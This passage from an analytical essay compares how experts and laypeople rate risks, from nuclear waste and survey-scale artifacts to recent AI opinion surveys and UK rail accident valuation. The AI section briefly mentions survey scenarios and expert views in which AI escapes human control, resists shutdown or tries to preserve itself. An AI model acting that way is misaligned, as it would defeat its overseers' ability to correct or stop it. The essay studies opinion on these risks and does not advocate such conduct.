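Comparisons between employers test the attitudes-and-roles view more directly. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, studied 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those in universities or in state and local government saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than did business consultants and those in federal organizations or private research laboratories. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for field of research. Industrial and academic toxicologists show a similar split, but this sample covers many fields.

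Federal employees, like the consultants, saw less risk, although a simple explanation based on profit would group them with the other public employees. The federal government was responsible for disposing of the country's nuclear waste, while state governments had to worry about receiving it. This fits Sjöberg's idea that people give lower ratings to risks they are responsible for managing. As with the toxicologists, though, people who already thought nuclear power was safe may have been more willing to take those jobs.

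Barke and Jenkins-Smith also found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear power than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Some of this could be because the fields mean different things by "risk", if engineers learn to treat it as an expected value and biologists don't. A scientist's employer is less likely to affect what they mean by the word.

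People who work with a hazard do not always rate its risk as low. In *Risk Perception by Industrial Radiographers*, Orton, Sjöberg and colleagues (2001) surveyed people in Hungary and the UK who use radiation to inspect things like welds. Their average ratings across a list of risks did not differ significantly from those of 1,461 UK citizens, but they rated their own risks from radiation considerably higher. Radiographers work close to strong sources, so they may just have been reporting that they are in more danger than most people. They also have less reason than a reactor designer to defend the technology. A survey that grouped both as "practitioners" would average the ratings of people whose jobs could influence them in opposite directions.

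### Scores that have no common zero

Even a perfect definition of "risk" would not make every score comparable. On the 1979 scale, which started from a 10 for the least risky item, a hazard's score is 10*r*/*m*. Here *r* is how risky the respondent thinks the hazard is, and *m*, which the researcher never sees, is how risky they think their least risky item is.

Suppose two people agree that motor vehicles kill 50,000 Americans a year, and both define risk as annual deaths. They disagree only about food coloring, the safest item on the list, which one thinks kills one person a year and the other thinks kills ten. If both score food coloring as 10 and rate other hazards in proportion, the first gives motor vehicles 500,000 and the second gives them 50,000. Their scores for motor vehicles differ tenfold even though they agree about the number of deaths. The experts' higher scores for 26 of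 the 30 hazards are therefore weak evidence of disagreement about those hazards.

Comparing two scores from the same person avoids the problem. If a respondent gives nuclear power 200 and X-rays 50, the ratio is 4 whatever they think of food coloring, because *m* cancels out. Researchers can then ask whether that ratio is larger for laypeople than for experts. Ratios still depend on how people use numbers, since one person may write "twice as risky" where another would write "ten times as risky". Rankings are safer to compare. The experts of 1979 ranked X-rays above nuclear power and the lay groups did the reverse, which no choice of anchor or spread could have produced.

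Most later surveys used scales with fixed ends, such as 1 to 7, which respondents can interpret differently. A safety inspector who has seen several fatal accidents may save the 7 for something equally bad, while a student may use it for anything that sounds alarming. The inspector's 4 and the student's 6 could then describe the same opinion.

### What a rewording can do

In the influenza experiment, a slight change in the question altered the estimated death rate more than 60-fold. If a rewording moves everyone's answers equally, the gap between groups stays the same, but people who know a figure have less reason to be swayed by the wording. Suppose a specialist says that 50 in every 100,000 people with influenza die, whichever way the question is worded. Laypeople who estimated the rate directly gave 393, so she would seem to underestimate the danger about eightfold compared with them.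 She would seem to overestimate it about eightfold compared with laypeople who estimated the total number of deaths, because their answers implied a rate of 6.

Practitioners and laypeople also learn about hazards from different documents. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment with two leaflets for the same oral contraceptive, one written by the manufacturer for doctors and the other for patients. Readers of the patients' leaflet thought the drug made death from blood clots 5.1 times as likely, while readers of the doctors' leaflet said 2.5 times. But readers of the patients' leaflet put the overall death rate at 1 in 40,000, and readers of the doctors' leaflet put it at 1 in 2,000. Which group seemed more worried therefore depended on the question. A researcher who asked real doctors and patients only one of these questions could easily mistake an effect of the leaflets for a difference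 between the two groups.

The period a question covers matters too. A fatal car accident happened about once in 3.5 million trips, which makes a seat belt seem hardly worth the trouble, but over 50 years of driving the chance of dying comes to about 1%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure were more favorable to seat belts. Or suppose there are 400 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, and their accidents are independent. An engineer who is used to thinking about one reactor for one year will call a disaster very unlikely, but the chance of at least one somewhere in the next 70 years is about 94%. A layperson who expects to see a disaster in her lifetime is using the same annual probability for each reactor as the engineer.

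Surveys should also specify whose risk they mean. People tend to rate risks as smaller for themselves than for others, so a question about "the risk of drinking" could get either rating. Sjöberg found that women are more worried than men about most risks, but the difference is smaller when the question is about risk to oneself. Samples of technical experts are often mostly men. If the public sample is half women, a question about risk to people in general will tend to produce a wider gap between experts and the public than one about personal risk, even if expertise makes no difference.

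Swedish pollsters had a similar problem with nuclear waste. In one poll, 58% of the public said they "accepted" a local repository, and some observers concluded that Sweden had solved the issue. Other polls asked whether people were "positive" to one and found strong opposition. In 1995, the northern community of Storuman held a referendum on whether to let the site search continue there, and 70.5% voted no. In a 2001 survey of other communities, Sjöberg instead asked people how they would vote in a referendum, a question that at least refers to one definite act.

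### Asking about probability and severity separately

One remedy is to ask respondents separately how likely a disaster at the plant is in the next year and how many people it would kill. In the example at the start of the section, if definitions caused the gap, both groups would answer 1 in 10,000 and 100,000. If laypeople had the facts wrong, they would put the likelihood at 1 in 100. Researchers can multiply each respondent's two answers to get the number of deaths that person expects, then check how closely risk scores track that number.

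Because Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg asked about years and depth as well as "risk", they could see that the public did not think worse of nuclear waste than experts in every respect. With only a rating for "risk", one would have guessed that it did.

Separate questions have problems of their own. Many people find small probabilities hard to express, and the answer format affects how well they do it. Wright and colleagues describe a forecasting study in which 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. They recommend letting experts break a problem down in their own way and answer in the form they prefer. Researchers comparing groups could allow this as long as the answers convert to the same quantity, as "one in 10,000 a year" and "once in 10,000 years" do. An answer such as "very unlikely" wouldn't be usable because it doesn't correspond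 to a specific number.

Separate questions also can't distinguish practitioners who count only expected deaths from those who lower their rating of their own hazard, because both groups would answer 1 in 10,000 and 100,000 and give B a 1.

### Anchoring vignettes and measurement invariance

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary cases that everyone rates on the same scale as the real ones. Political scientists and health researchers developed them in the early 2000s to compare survey answers between countries. In a survey about hazards, one vignette might describe a machine that kills 10 people every year, and another a machine that kills 1,000. An inspector might rate these machines 2 and 4, while a student rates them 4 and 6. The inspector's 3 for nuclear power would then mean much the same as the student's 5, because each is halfway between that person's ratings of the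 two machines.

The method assumes that respondents understand each vignette in the same way and use the scale for imaginary hazards as they do for real ones. Practitioners could break the second assumption by rating the imaginary machine honestly but understating the risk of the real reactor to defend it. Knowing whether they do this would be useful in a comparison of experts and laypeople.

Vignettes can also test definitions directly. Suppose respondents rate two imaginary hazards, one that kills 10 people every year and one that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both have the same expected annual deaths, everyone sees the same figures, and no respondent works with either hazard. If practitioners rate the two equally and laypeople rate the second higher, the groups probably mean different things by "risk".

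To check for probability neglect, researchers could give some respondents a version in which the chance is 1 in 10 million. Scores should fall from 1 to −2 among practitioners who use the logarithm of expected deaths, and from 3 to 1.5 among laypeople who average that with the logarithm of deaths in the worst year. Researchers would need to question anyone whose score didn't change.

Measurement invariance is a statistical test of whether a set of questions works the same way in two groups. It needs several questions about each hazard, for example how risky it is, how much it worries the respondent and how strictly the government should regulate it. The usual model treats each answer as

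answer = *a* + *b* × (underlying opinion) + error

where *b* is how strongly the answer responds to the person's opinion, and *a* is the answer they would give if that opinion were at zero. If *b* is the same in both groups, the questions are related to opinion in the same way. To compare the groups' averages, *a* must be the same as well. Suppose engineers and laypeople have identical opinions, but the engineers' *a* for the question about risk is one point lower because they dislike the word. They will score one point lower on it and no lower on the others.

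Sjöberg claims that experts' risk perception has the same structure as the public's. Similar structure is roughly evidence that *b* is similar, but it doesn't show that *a* is, so it can't show whether a lower average from experts reflects a lower opinion of the danger. The test also can't separate that opinion from a general habit of giving low scores. If the engineers' answers to all the questions are one point lower, the model will count the difference as opinion, though it might come from the habit. Vignettes could reveal that habit.

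Studies that apply either method to experts' and laypeople's ratings of hazards are hard to find. The nine comparisons that Rowe and Wright reviewed predate vignettes.

### A survey that could settle it

A decisive survey could recruit both reactor engineers and dam engineers, so that each group served as a comparison for the other's hazard. It could include designers and safety inspectors from each industry. The laypeople should match the engineers in age, gender and education. Rowe and Wright proposed a template for documenting who the experts are and what their work involves, which would let readers judge whether each person was an expert on the hazard they rated.

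The hazards should cover all four boxes of the table on reactors, dams, worker doses and radon. A random half of the respondents would rate the "risk" of each hazard. The other half would estimate its expected annual fatalities, after being told that rare disasters count. The split matters because people who have just estimated deaths may take "risk" to mean deaths. Everyone would then rate the vignettes and give separate answers for probability and severity.

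Each view predicts a different set of gaps for the numbers in the worked example. The table shows laypeople's average score minus the average score of the practitioners who work on B. Expected deaths are also on the logarithmic scale.

| What respondents score | Different-meanings view | Factual-error view | Attitudes-and-roles view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "risk" of B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B's expected annual fatalities | 0 | 2 | 0, if the job affects scores but not beliefs |
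| The "risk" of an imaginary hazard with B's figures | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The "risk" of a real hazard just like B that others manage | 2 | 2, if laypeople exaggerate its chances too | 0 |

Real results would almost certainly fall between these columns. If the gap were 2 points for B and 0.5 for the imaginary hazard, a reasonable first estimate is that differing definitions produce about a quarter of the practitioners' apparent underestimation. Researchers should publish individual answers as well as averages, because a gap of 0.5 could mean that everyone differs slightly or that a quarter of the laypeople use a completely different definition.

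A single survey still couldn't show whether the job changes people's views or attracts people who already hold them. To find out, researchers would need to survey engineering students before they choose an employer and again several years later.

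## What surveys of AI experts and the public have measured

No published survey about artificial intelligence seems to follow that design, but researchers have asked AI experts and the public how concerned they are, how risky AI is, how likely particular disasters are and how severe they would be. We can use the answers to see whether the gap between the groups depends on the question, but not to tell which group is closer to the truth, because nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes.

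### Concern and overall impact

The largest comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. During 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. It asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. As eWeek reported, 51% of the public were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. Among the experts, 47% were more excited, compared with 11% of the public. The public's answers had hardly changed when Pew Research Center (2026) repeated the question in June 2026, with 52% more concerned and 9% more excited.

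The question asks people to weigh their excitement against their concern, and it doesn't mention any particular harm or probability. An engineer who expects AI to cure several diseases but also sees a 5% chance that it kills millions of people might truthfully say that she is more excited than concerned. An office worker who expects to lose his job to AI, and thinks talk of catastrophe is silly, would say the opposite. Anyone who read only their answers would conclude that the engineer sees less danger.

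Many Americans seem to have jobs in mind. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by becoming mentally dependent on AI, at 56%. The 1979 survey specified death as the harm, but when a question is only about concern, respondents choose which harm to think about. Two people can then give different answers without disagreeing about any one harm.

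Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. Their abstract lists perceived risk among the topics, but they did not ask respondents to rate risk. The closest question was "In its current state, how do you perceive the impact of AI on society?", answered on a five-point scale. Among the public, 83% rated the impact as negative, compared with 46% of practitioners.

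They also asked how people perceived the impact "to change long-term", for example over the next 10 years. Negative answers fell to 77% among the public but rose to 51% among practitioners. These shifts are hard to interpret because some respondents may have judged AI's eventual impact and others how it will differ from today's. Only 33% of these practitioners gave a favorable long-term answer, which Loakman and Lin compare with 56% of Pew's experts.

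### Experts and the public rate 71 possible futures

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, came much closer to a traditional psychometric survey. They wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, ranging from promoting innovation to destroying humanity. Their respondents were 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. (The abstract says 1,110, but the researchers recruited 1,354 people and excluded 254.) Each person rated a random 15 scenarios on six-point scales, answering these questions among others:

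- Likelihood: "How likely is it that this development will occur within the next 10 years"?
- Risk: "How do you assess the risk of this development for yourself personally"?
- Benefit: how useful is this development?
- Value: "Assuming this development comes true, would you consider it positive or negative"?

The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which 0 is the midpoint.

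| Average over all scenarios | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky, more useful and less bad overall than the public did. All four differences are statistically significant but not large. The gap in risk ratings is about 0.4 points on the original six-point scale.

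The averages also combine very different scenarios, some of which are below.

| In 10 years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 | −80.8 | −43.4 |
| escapes human control | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 | −50.8 | −45.8 |
| destroys many jobs | 56.5 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.7 | 2.9 | −33.5 |
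| helps criminals who misuse it | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 | −92.1 | −66.1 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47.4 | 29.7 | 12.8 | 45.9 | 38.5 | −15.1 |
| explains its decisions | 30.2 | −0.1 | −50.8 | 11.3 | 52.4 | 5.6 |

The experts saw more risk than the public did in criminal misuse, in AI that favors certain groups of people and in AI that writes the news. The public saw more risk in AI that makes medical decisions, flies planes or becomes more intelligent than humans.

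Experts and the public gave job losses nearly the same risk score, but the public considered them clearly bad while experts considered them about neutral. Different definitions of "risk" can't easily explain this gap, because the groups disagreed on the question about value, not the one about risk. The experts may expect the gains to outweigh the losses, or they may feel their own jobs are safe. They rated AI as less of a risk to their own professional future than the public did.

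### What "risk" meant in these ratings

The public's risk scores exceeded the experts' by 15.4 points on average, but the gap was smaller for the destruction of humanity (11.6) and loss of human control (13.3). The widest gaps were for harmless-sounding scenarios, such as AI that explains its decisions (62.1) or helps people have better relationships (63.9). If laypeople include catastrophic potential in their idea of risk and experts don't, as the best-known version of the different-meanings view holds, the gap should be widest for catastrophes.

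That is weak evidence against the view. The question asked about risk "for yourself personally", which doesn't depend on how many other people die, so a respondent who normally gives extra weight to mass death had no reason to do so here. Brauner and colleagues also asked about harm to society as a whole, but left those answers out of their analysis because they correlated so strongly with the answers about personal risk. Also, each expert rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so the expert average for any one scenario comes from about 25 people.

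Oddly, the public also rated AI destroying humanity as slightly less negative, on average, than AI supervising people's private lives (−43.4 and −50.6). Few people can really believe that extinction would be less bad, so some may have found it too far-fetched to take seriously or answered without much thought. Brauner and colleagues say that brief scenarios like these capture feelings more than careful judgments.

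The experts' answers are more informative about whether they treat risk as an expectation value. If they do, their risk scores should rise with likelihood. Across the 71 scenarios, the correlation between likelihood and risk was only .04 for experts and .15 for the public. But the worst developments tend to seem less likely, which could hide a relationship. The value question helps here, since it asks how good or bad a development would be if it happened. Write *r*<sub>RL</sub> for the correlation between risk and likelihood, *r*<sub>RV</sub> for risk and value, and *r*<sub>LV</sub> for likelihood and value. The correlation between risk and likelihood that remains after holding value constant is

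(*r*<sub>RL</sub> − *r*<sub>RV</sub> *r*<sub>LV</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>RV</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>LV</sub>²)]

After adjusting for how bad each scenario seemed, the correlation between likelihood and risk is about .39 for experts (calculated from the published correlations of .044, −.754 and .272) and about .32 for the public (from .150, −.800 and .054). So when two scenarios seemed equally bad, both groups tended to give the likelier one a somewhat higher risk score, to a similar degree. In both groups, risk scores depended far more on how bad a scenario seemed than on how likely it seemed.

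This fits poorly with the idea that experts multiply probability by harm while laypeople respond to how awful something sounds. These experts' ratings show little sign of such a calculation, though the test is rough because a six-point scale can't distinguish a chance of one in a hundred from one in a million.

Brauner and colleagues also emphasize that risk counts for less in experts' overall judgments than in the public's. They predicted each person's average value score from that person's average risk and benefit scores. The coefficient for risk was −.195 for experts and −.361 for the public, while the coefficients for benefit were much closer, at .623 and .703. This suggests that, among people who see a lot of risk in AI, experts are more likely than laypeople to still think well of it.

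However, the difference nearly disappears when the researchers compare scenarios instead of people. The coefficients for risk are −.483 for experts and −.504 for the public, so both groups valued riskier scenarios less, by about the same amount. One explanation for the mismatch between the two comparisons is that laypeople have a more general like or dislike of AI, which affects all their answers. Their average risk and benefit scores correlated at −.64, compared with −.29 for experts.

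We can't learn much from either result about how the two groups define "risk", because people can mean the same thing by the word and care about it to different degrees. The experts also answered in English and the public in German, and 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public. Either difference could produce a gap in risk scores unrelated to expertise.

### Asking about likelihood and impact separately

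A survey can avoid the ambiguity of "risk" by asking about likelihood and impact separately. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues did this with 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters, surveyed in October 2023. Respondents read descriptions of 18 scenarios and rated each on two sliders. For extinction, the first question was how likely it is that "in the next decade or two AI leads to human extinction", from 0% to 100%. The second was "How impactful do you think human extinction might be for society?", from negligible to catastrophic.

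The voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than the experts did. In the units of the researchers' statistical model, the gap in impact (0.649) was about twice the gap in likelihood (0.306). The groups mostly agreed on how the risks ranked, and both considered existential disasters, such as extinction or the collapse of civilization, much less likely than economic or ethical problems but much more damaging. Compared with the experts, though, voters thought existential disasters especially likely, and attacks by terrorists using AI both especially likely and especially damaging.

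Experts and laypeople gave different answers when asked how likely a described event was. Their answers should have been similar if they disagreed only because they defined "risk" differently, so this is the best evidence in these surveys that the groups hold different beliefs about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts too complacent, and they note that experts may have an incentive to play down risks they help create.

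The gap in impact is harder to interpret because "Major" can mean anything from a recession to a war. Some scenarios are also ambiguous. For example, a voter might think "a major disruption of the economy" has happened when a few factories close. Extinction provides a partial check, much like an anchoring vignette, because people can hardly disagree about how bad it would be for society. Anyone who rates it below "Catastrophic" is probably using the slider in an unusual way.

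Nobody in this study rated "risk" itself, so we know that a gap remains without the word, but not whether the gap would have been wider with it.

### Fixing what counts as a catastrophe

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds of this with 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The researchers defined every level. For example, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or equally large damage to things like democracy or privacy.

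The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies take no new precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. If everyone instead made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts still put five above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

These answers are far easier to interpret than "more concerned than excited", but the definition still covers very different outcomes. If the thresholds for deaths and money were equivalent, one death would equal a loss of at most $100,000. An expert who gives false information the panel's average 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe may be picturing a financial crash in which nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have imagined different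 routes to the same level of harm.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the estimates. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, and got estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The respondents also differed, since tournament forecasters include generalists chosen for their accuracy, who tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than specialists do. But the two groups were also answering different questions, and a reader who saw only "chance of an AI catastrophe" might think they disagreed about the facts by a factor of at least 30.

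The Delphi experts also chose the three risks that most concerned them, and their choices did not always match their severity ratings. Weapons and cyberattacks were near the top of both lists, but overreliance on AI ranked 8th as a concern and 20th for severity. Experts may worry about things that a severity scale leaves out, or the mismatch may arise because different experts answered each question. They rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top concerns from all 24 risks, so an AI security specialist could name overreliance without having rated its severity.

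If experts' own concern differs this much from their severity ratings, we can't compare the public's concern in one survey with experts' severity ratings in another and attribute the gap to expertise.

### Differences in knowledge and forecasts

Experts and the public disagree about some of AI's likely effects even when the question doesn't mention risk. The experts surveyed by Brauner and colleagues gave an average likelihood of 69.3 to AI improving our health within ten years, while the public gave it 19.7. The experts also leaned toward expecting AI to create many jobs (16.0), while the public leaned against it (−30.5). With such different expectations, the two groups could define risk the same way and still rate it very differently. It is hard to predict which group would rate the risk higher, though, since more powerful AI could do more harm as well as more good.

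Experts also disagree with one another about what AI will be like. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that it won't have goals of its own and that we can always turn it off. Experts in the other see future AI as an agent that may resist control and try to preserve itself. Experts in the two clusters may define risk the same way but have very different ideas of the hazard.

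Field also asked the experts how well they knew some ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Similarly, 15% of the experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

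Field suggests that much of the skepticism about catastrophic AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. This would mean that the disagreement comes partly from a lack of information among some of the experts themselves. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was only −.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. People who are already worried about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, which could explain part of the correlation. When Field had the experts read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, their opinions barely changed. This result gives the theory little support, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do.

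In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The 89 people who answered both before and after the event estimated the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Those who had heard only a little about the topic raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. The ten self-described experts lowered theirs by an average of 4 points, but that change could easily be due to chance.

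Some of the audience may have wanted to agree with the speaker, but new arguments can apparently change people's estimates of a definite quantity within about an hour, even when the question's meaning stays the same. Unlike in Field's sample, prior familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event, so we shouldn't assume that either learning about AI safety or being ignorant of it always makes people more worried.

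### Who counts as an expert

The Harvard audience also shows how much recruitment matters. Its starting median was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kestin and Soares had added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a lot since 2023. But the most obvious difference is that the audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Labeling these attendees "the public" and the researchers "experts" would make the public seem to think an AI catastrophe ten times as likely.

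The expert samples differ too.

| Survey | Experts | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,013 authors of AI publications living in the US | Through their publications |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 120 authors from three leading machine learning conferences | Emailed 8,000 people and offered $50 |
| Brauner and colleagues | 119 academic AI researchers, mostly in Germany | Invited about 450 contacts and authors, who could forward the survey |
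| Field | 111 machine learning researchers and professionals, including some AI safety researchers | Emailed 1,090 people, mostly conference authors |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI harms and governance | Used invitations, referrals and self-nomination |
| Loakman and Lin | 76 AI academics and industry professionals, mostly in Europe | Used university email lists, social media and industry contacts |

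The "AI experts" in this table could include both someone who builds image classifiers and someone who studies AI-enabled weapons for a think tank. The Delphi panel qualified through their work on AI's risks, so they may be more worried than AI researchers in general, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The panel's 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the 15% of Pew's experts who are more concerned than excited come from different groups answering different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that experts have changed their minds.

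Low response rates add another uncertainty. Only 1.5% of the researchers whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed took part, and about 10% of those Field contacted did. If people with strong opinions about AI risk are more likely to reply, the respondents could be much more or much less worried than researchers in general. The public samples also differ. Pew used its standing panel of US adults, while Loakman and Lin found many of their laypeople through Reddit and a survey-exchange website, and 30% of them worked in technology.

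### Which explanation fits best

Overall, these surveys suggest that experts and the public disagree about AI mostly because they expect different things from it. The two groups gave different probabilities for the same described events and had different expectations of what AI will do over the next ten years. This is close to the factual-error view, but it doesn't assume that laypeople are the ones in error. In 1979, researchers could check beliefs about most hazards against death statistics. For AI, a gap in beliefs doesn't show who is wrong, and experts can be as mistaken as anyone about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

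Attitudes and roles probably matter too. Experts and the public gave job losses almost the same risk score but disagreed about whether the losses would be bad. In Field's survey, industry professionals agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 on a five-point scale), academics slightly less (3.27) and AI safety researchers much less (1.57). The attitudes-and-roles view predicts that order, but the academics, who have no AI product to sell, were much closer to industry than to the safety researchers. There were also only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship program, and they had presumably chosen that work because they were already worried.

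These surveys give the least support to the view that experts and laypeople mean different things by "risk". The gap between the groups remained when researchers asked about likelihood, and the two groups in Brauner and colleagues' survey gave probability similar weight in their risk scores. I have only moderate confidence in this conclusion because none of the surveys directly tested how people define "risk". The researchers used only one of the previous section's tests for an artifact, which was to ask about likelihood and severity separately, and they never also asked the same people to rate "risk".

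A next step would be to have the public divide the same 100 points among the Delphi panel's severity levels. If laypeople and experts then assigned similar probabilities to a million deaths, much of the gap in other surveys would have to come from something besides beliefs about catastrophe. Vignettes about imaginary AI systems would test more directly how each group defines risk. None of these surveys asked whether a disaster that humanity could never recover from is riskier than one that kills nearly as many people but leaves survivors who can rebuild.

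## Whether people count one large disaster as worse than many small accidents

Psychologists have asked laypeople how much worse it would be for a catastrophe to kill everyone than to kill most people. Economists have asked about ordinary accidents, such as whether 30 deaths in one train crash are worse than 30 deaths in separate accidents. Unlike the disaster multiplier of 1979, the answers help to distinguish two explanations of why laypeople worry about catastrophes. After a researcher tells people how likely each outcome is and how many people it would kill, they should still give catastrophes extra weight if the worry reflects a value, as on the different-meanings view, but most of that weight should disappear if the worry reflects mistaken beliefs, as on the factual-error view.

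### Measuring extra weight

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) compares hazards that have the same expected deaths but different spreads of possible death tolls. Someone who prefers the narrower spread is catastrophe averse, and someone who prefers the wider one is catastrophe accepting.

Either preference can be reasonable. Suppose every flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. If the US president and vice president share a plane, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that both die. If they take separate planes, the chance of losing at least one of them is about twice as high, but the chance of losing both is one in a million. The expected number of deaths between them is 0.002 either way. A country that needs one of them alive should want them to fly separately. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that a family may prefer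 to fly together, because separate planes make it more likely that some of them will be left grieving for the others.

Risk analysts often use a formula that measures the harm to society from an accident that kills *N* people as *N*<sup>α</sup>. If α is 1, every death counts equally. An accident that kills 100 people is as bad as about 251 single-death accidents if α is 1.2, but only about 40 if α is 0.8.

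### Passengers on the London Underground

In 1987 a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people, and London Underground commissioned research on how much it should spend to prevent deaths. It could expect about half of the deaths over time to come from accidents that killed ten or more people, so it mattered whether passengers thought those deaths were worse than deaths in smaller accidents. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) concluded that passengers gave large accidents no extra weight. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the study in more detail.

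In early 1994, the researchers ran 30 focus groups with people who used both the Underground and cars. Respondents answered the main questions individually. Of the 222 who answered, 20% agreed that 25–30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% disagreed.

Respondents then chose between two safety schemes that cost the same and would each prevent 25–30 deaths over 25 years. More people preferred the scheme to prevent small accidents (46%) than the one to prevent large accidents (23%), and 31% thought them equally good. People with a preference also said how many deaths in small accidents would make the two schemes equal. On average, a death in a large accident counted 0.98 times as much as a death in a small one.

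But averaging ratios can mislead. Suppose half of a group counts deaths in large accidents twice as heavily as other deaths, and the other half counts them half as heavily. The mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which makes large accidents appear to matter more even though the group is evenly split. The researchers later switched to an index that scores each person's more valued option as 1 and the other as a fraction, then divides the group's average score for one option by its average for the other. With this index, the evenly split group has a ratio of 1, and the Underground result falls from 0.98 to 0.79.

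Philip Thomas, an engineering professor at City University London, objects in *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* that this index favors low values. It can hide strong opinions. If half of a group counts deaths in large accidents 100 times as heavily and everyone else counts all deaths equally, the index gives a ratio of only about 2. But the ordinary mean, which would exaggerate opinions like those, also showed no extra weight for large Underground accidents.

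A more serious problem is that respondents didn't fully accept the stated figures. In discussion, some doubted that money could prevent large accidents, whose causes are hard to predict. They may have preferred the other scheme because they thought it more likely to work. These doubts can't easily explain the answers to the agree-or-disagree question, which didn't mention spending.

Later British studies found similar attitudes to rail accidents. In 1998, 20% of 130 respondents thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Soon afterwards, a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and received heavy news coverage. When researchers repeated the study with 150 people from the London commuter area, the figure was 23%. The value people placed on preventing a rail death, relative to a road death, rose from 0.83 to 1.00, though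 the new sample also included more people who regularly used trains.

*Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) used two 2006 surveys, with about 3,000 respondents between them, to examine how an accident's scale and the victim's own responsibility affected the value of preventing a death. Respondents gave slightly more weight to deaths in large accidents. A death in a large collision counted 1.18 times as much as the death of a single passenger who was behaving responsibly in a train accident, and a death in a large tunnel fire counted 1.11 times as much. Responsibility had a much larger effect, as the death of a drunk passenger who fell from the platform counted only 0.33 times as much.

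### Officials who gave catastrophe more weight

British Rail had assumed that large accidents deserved much more weight. From 1994, it valued preventing a death at £2 million, 2.8 times the figure for roads, if the hazard threatened many people who had little control over it. The higher figure came from the judgments of people with long experience of safety decisions, who considered catastrophic potential and dread among other things. The rail industry dropped the higher figure in 2003, partly because the public surveys had not supported it.

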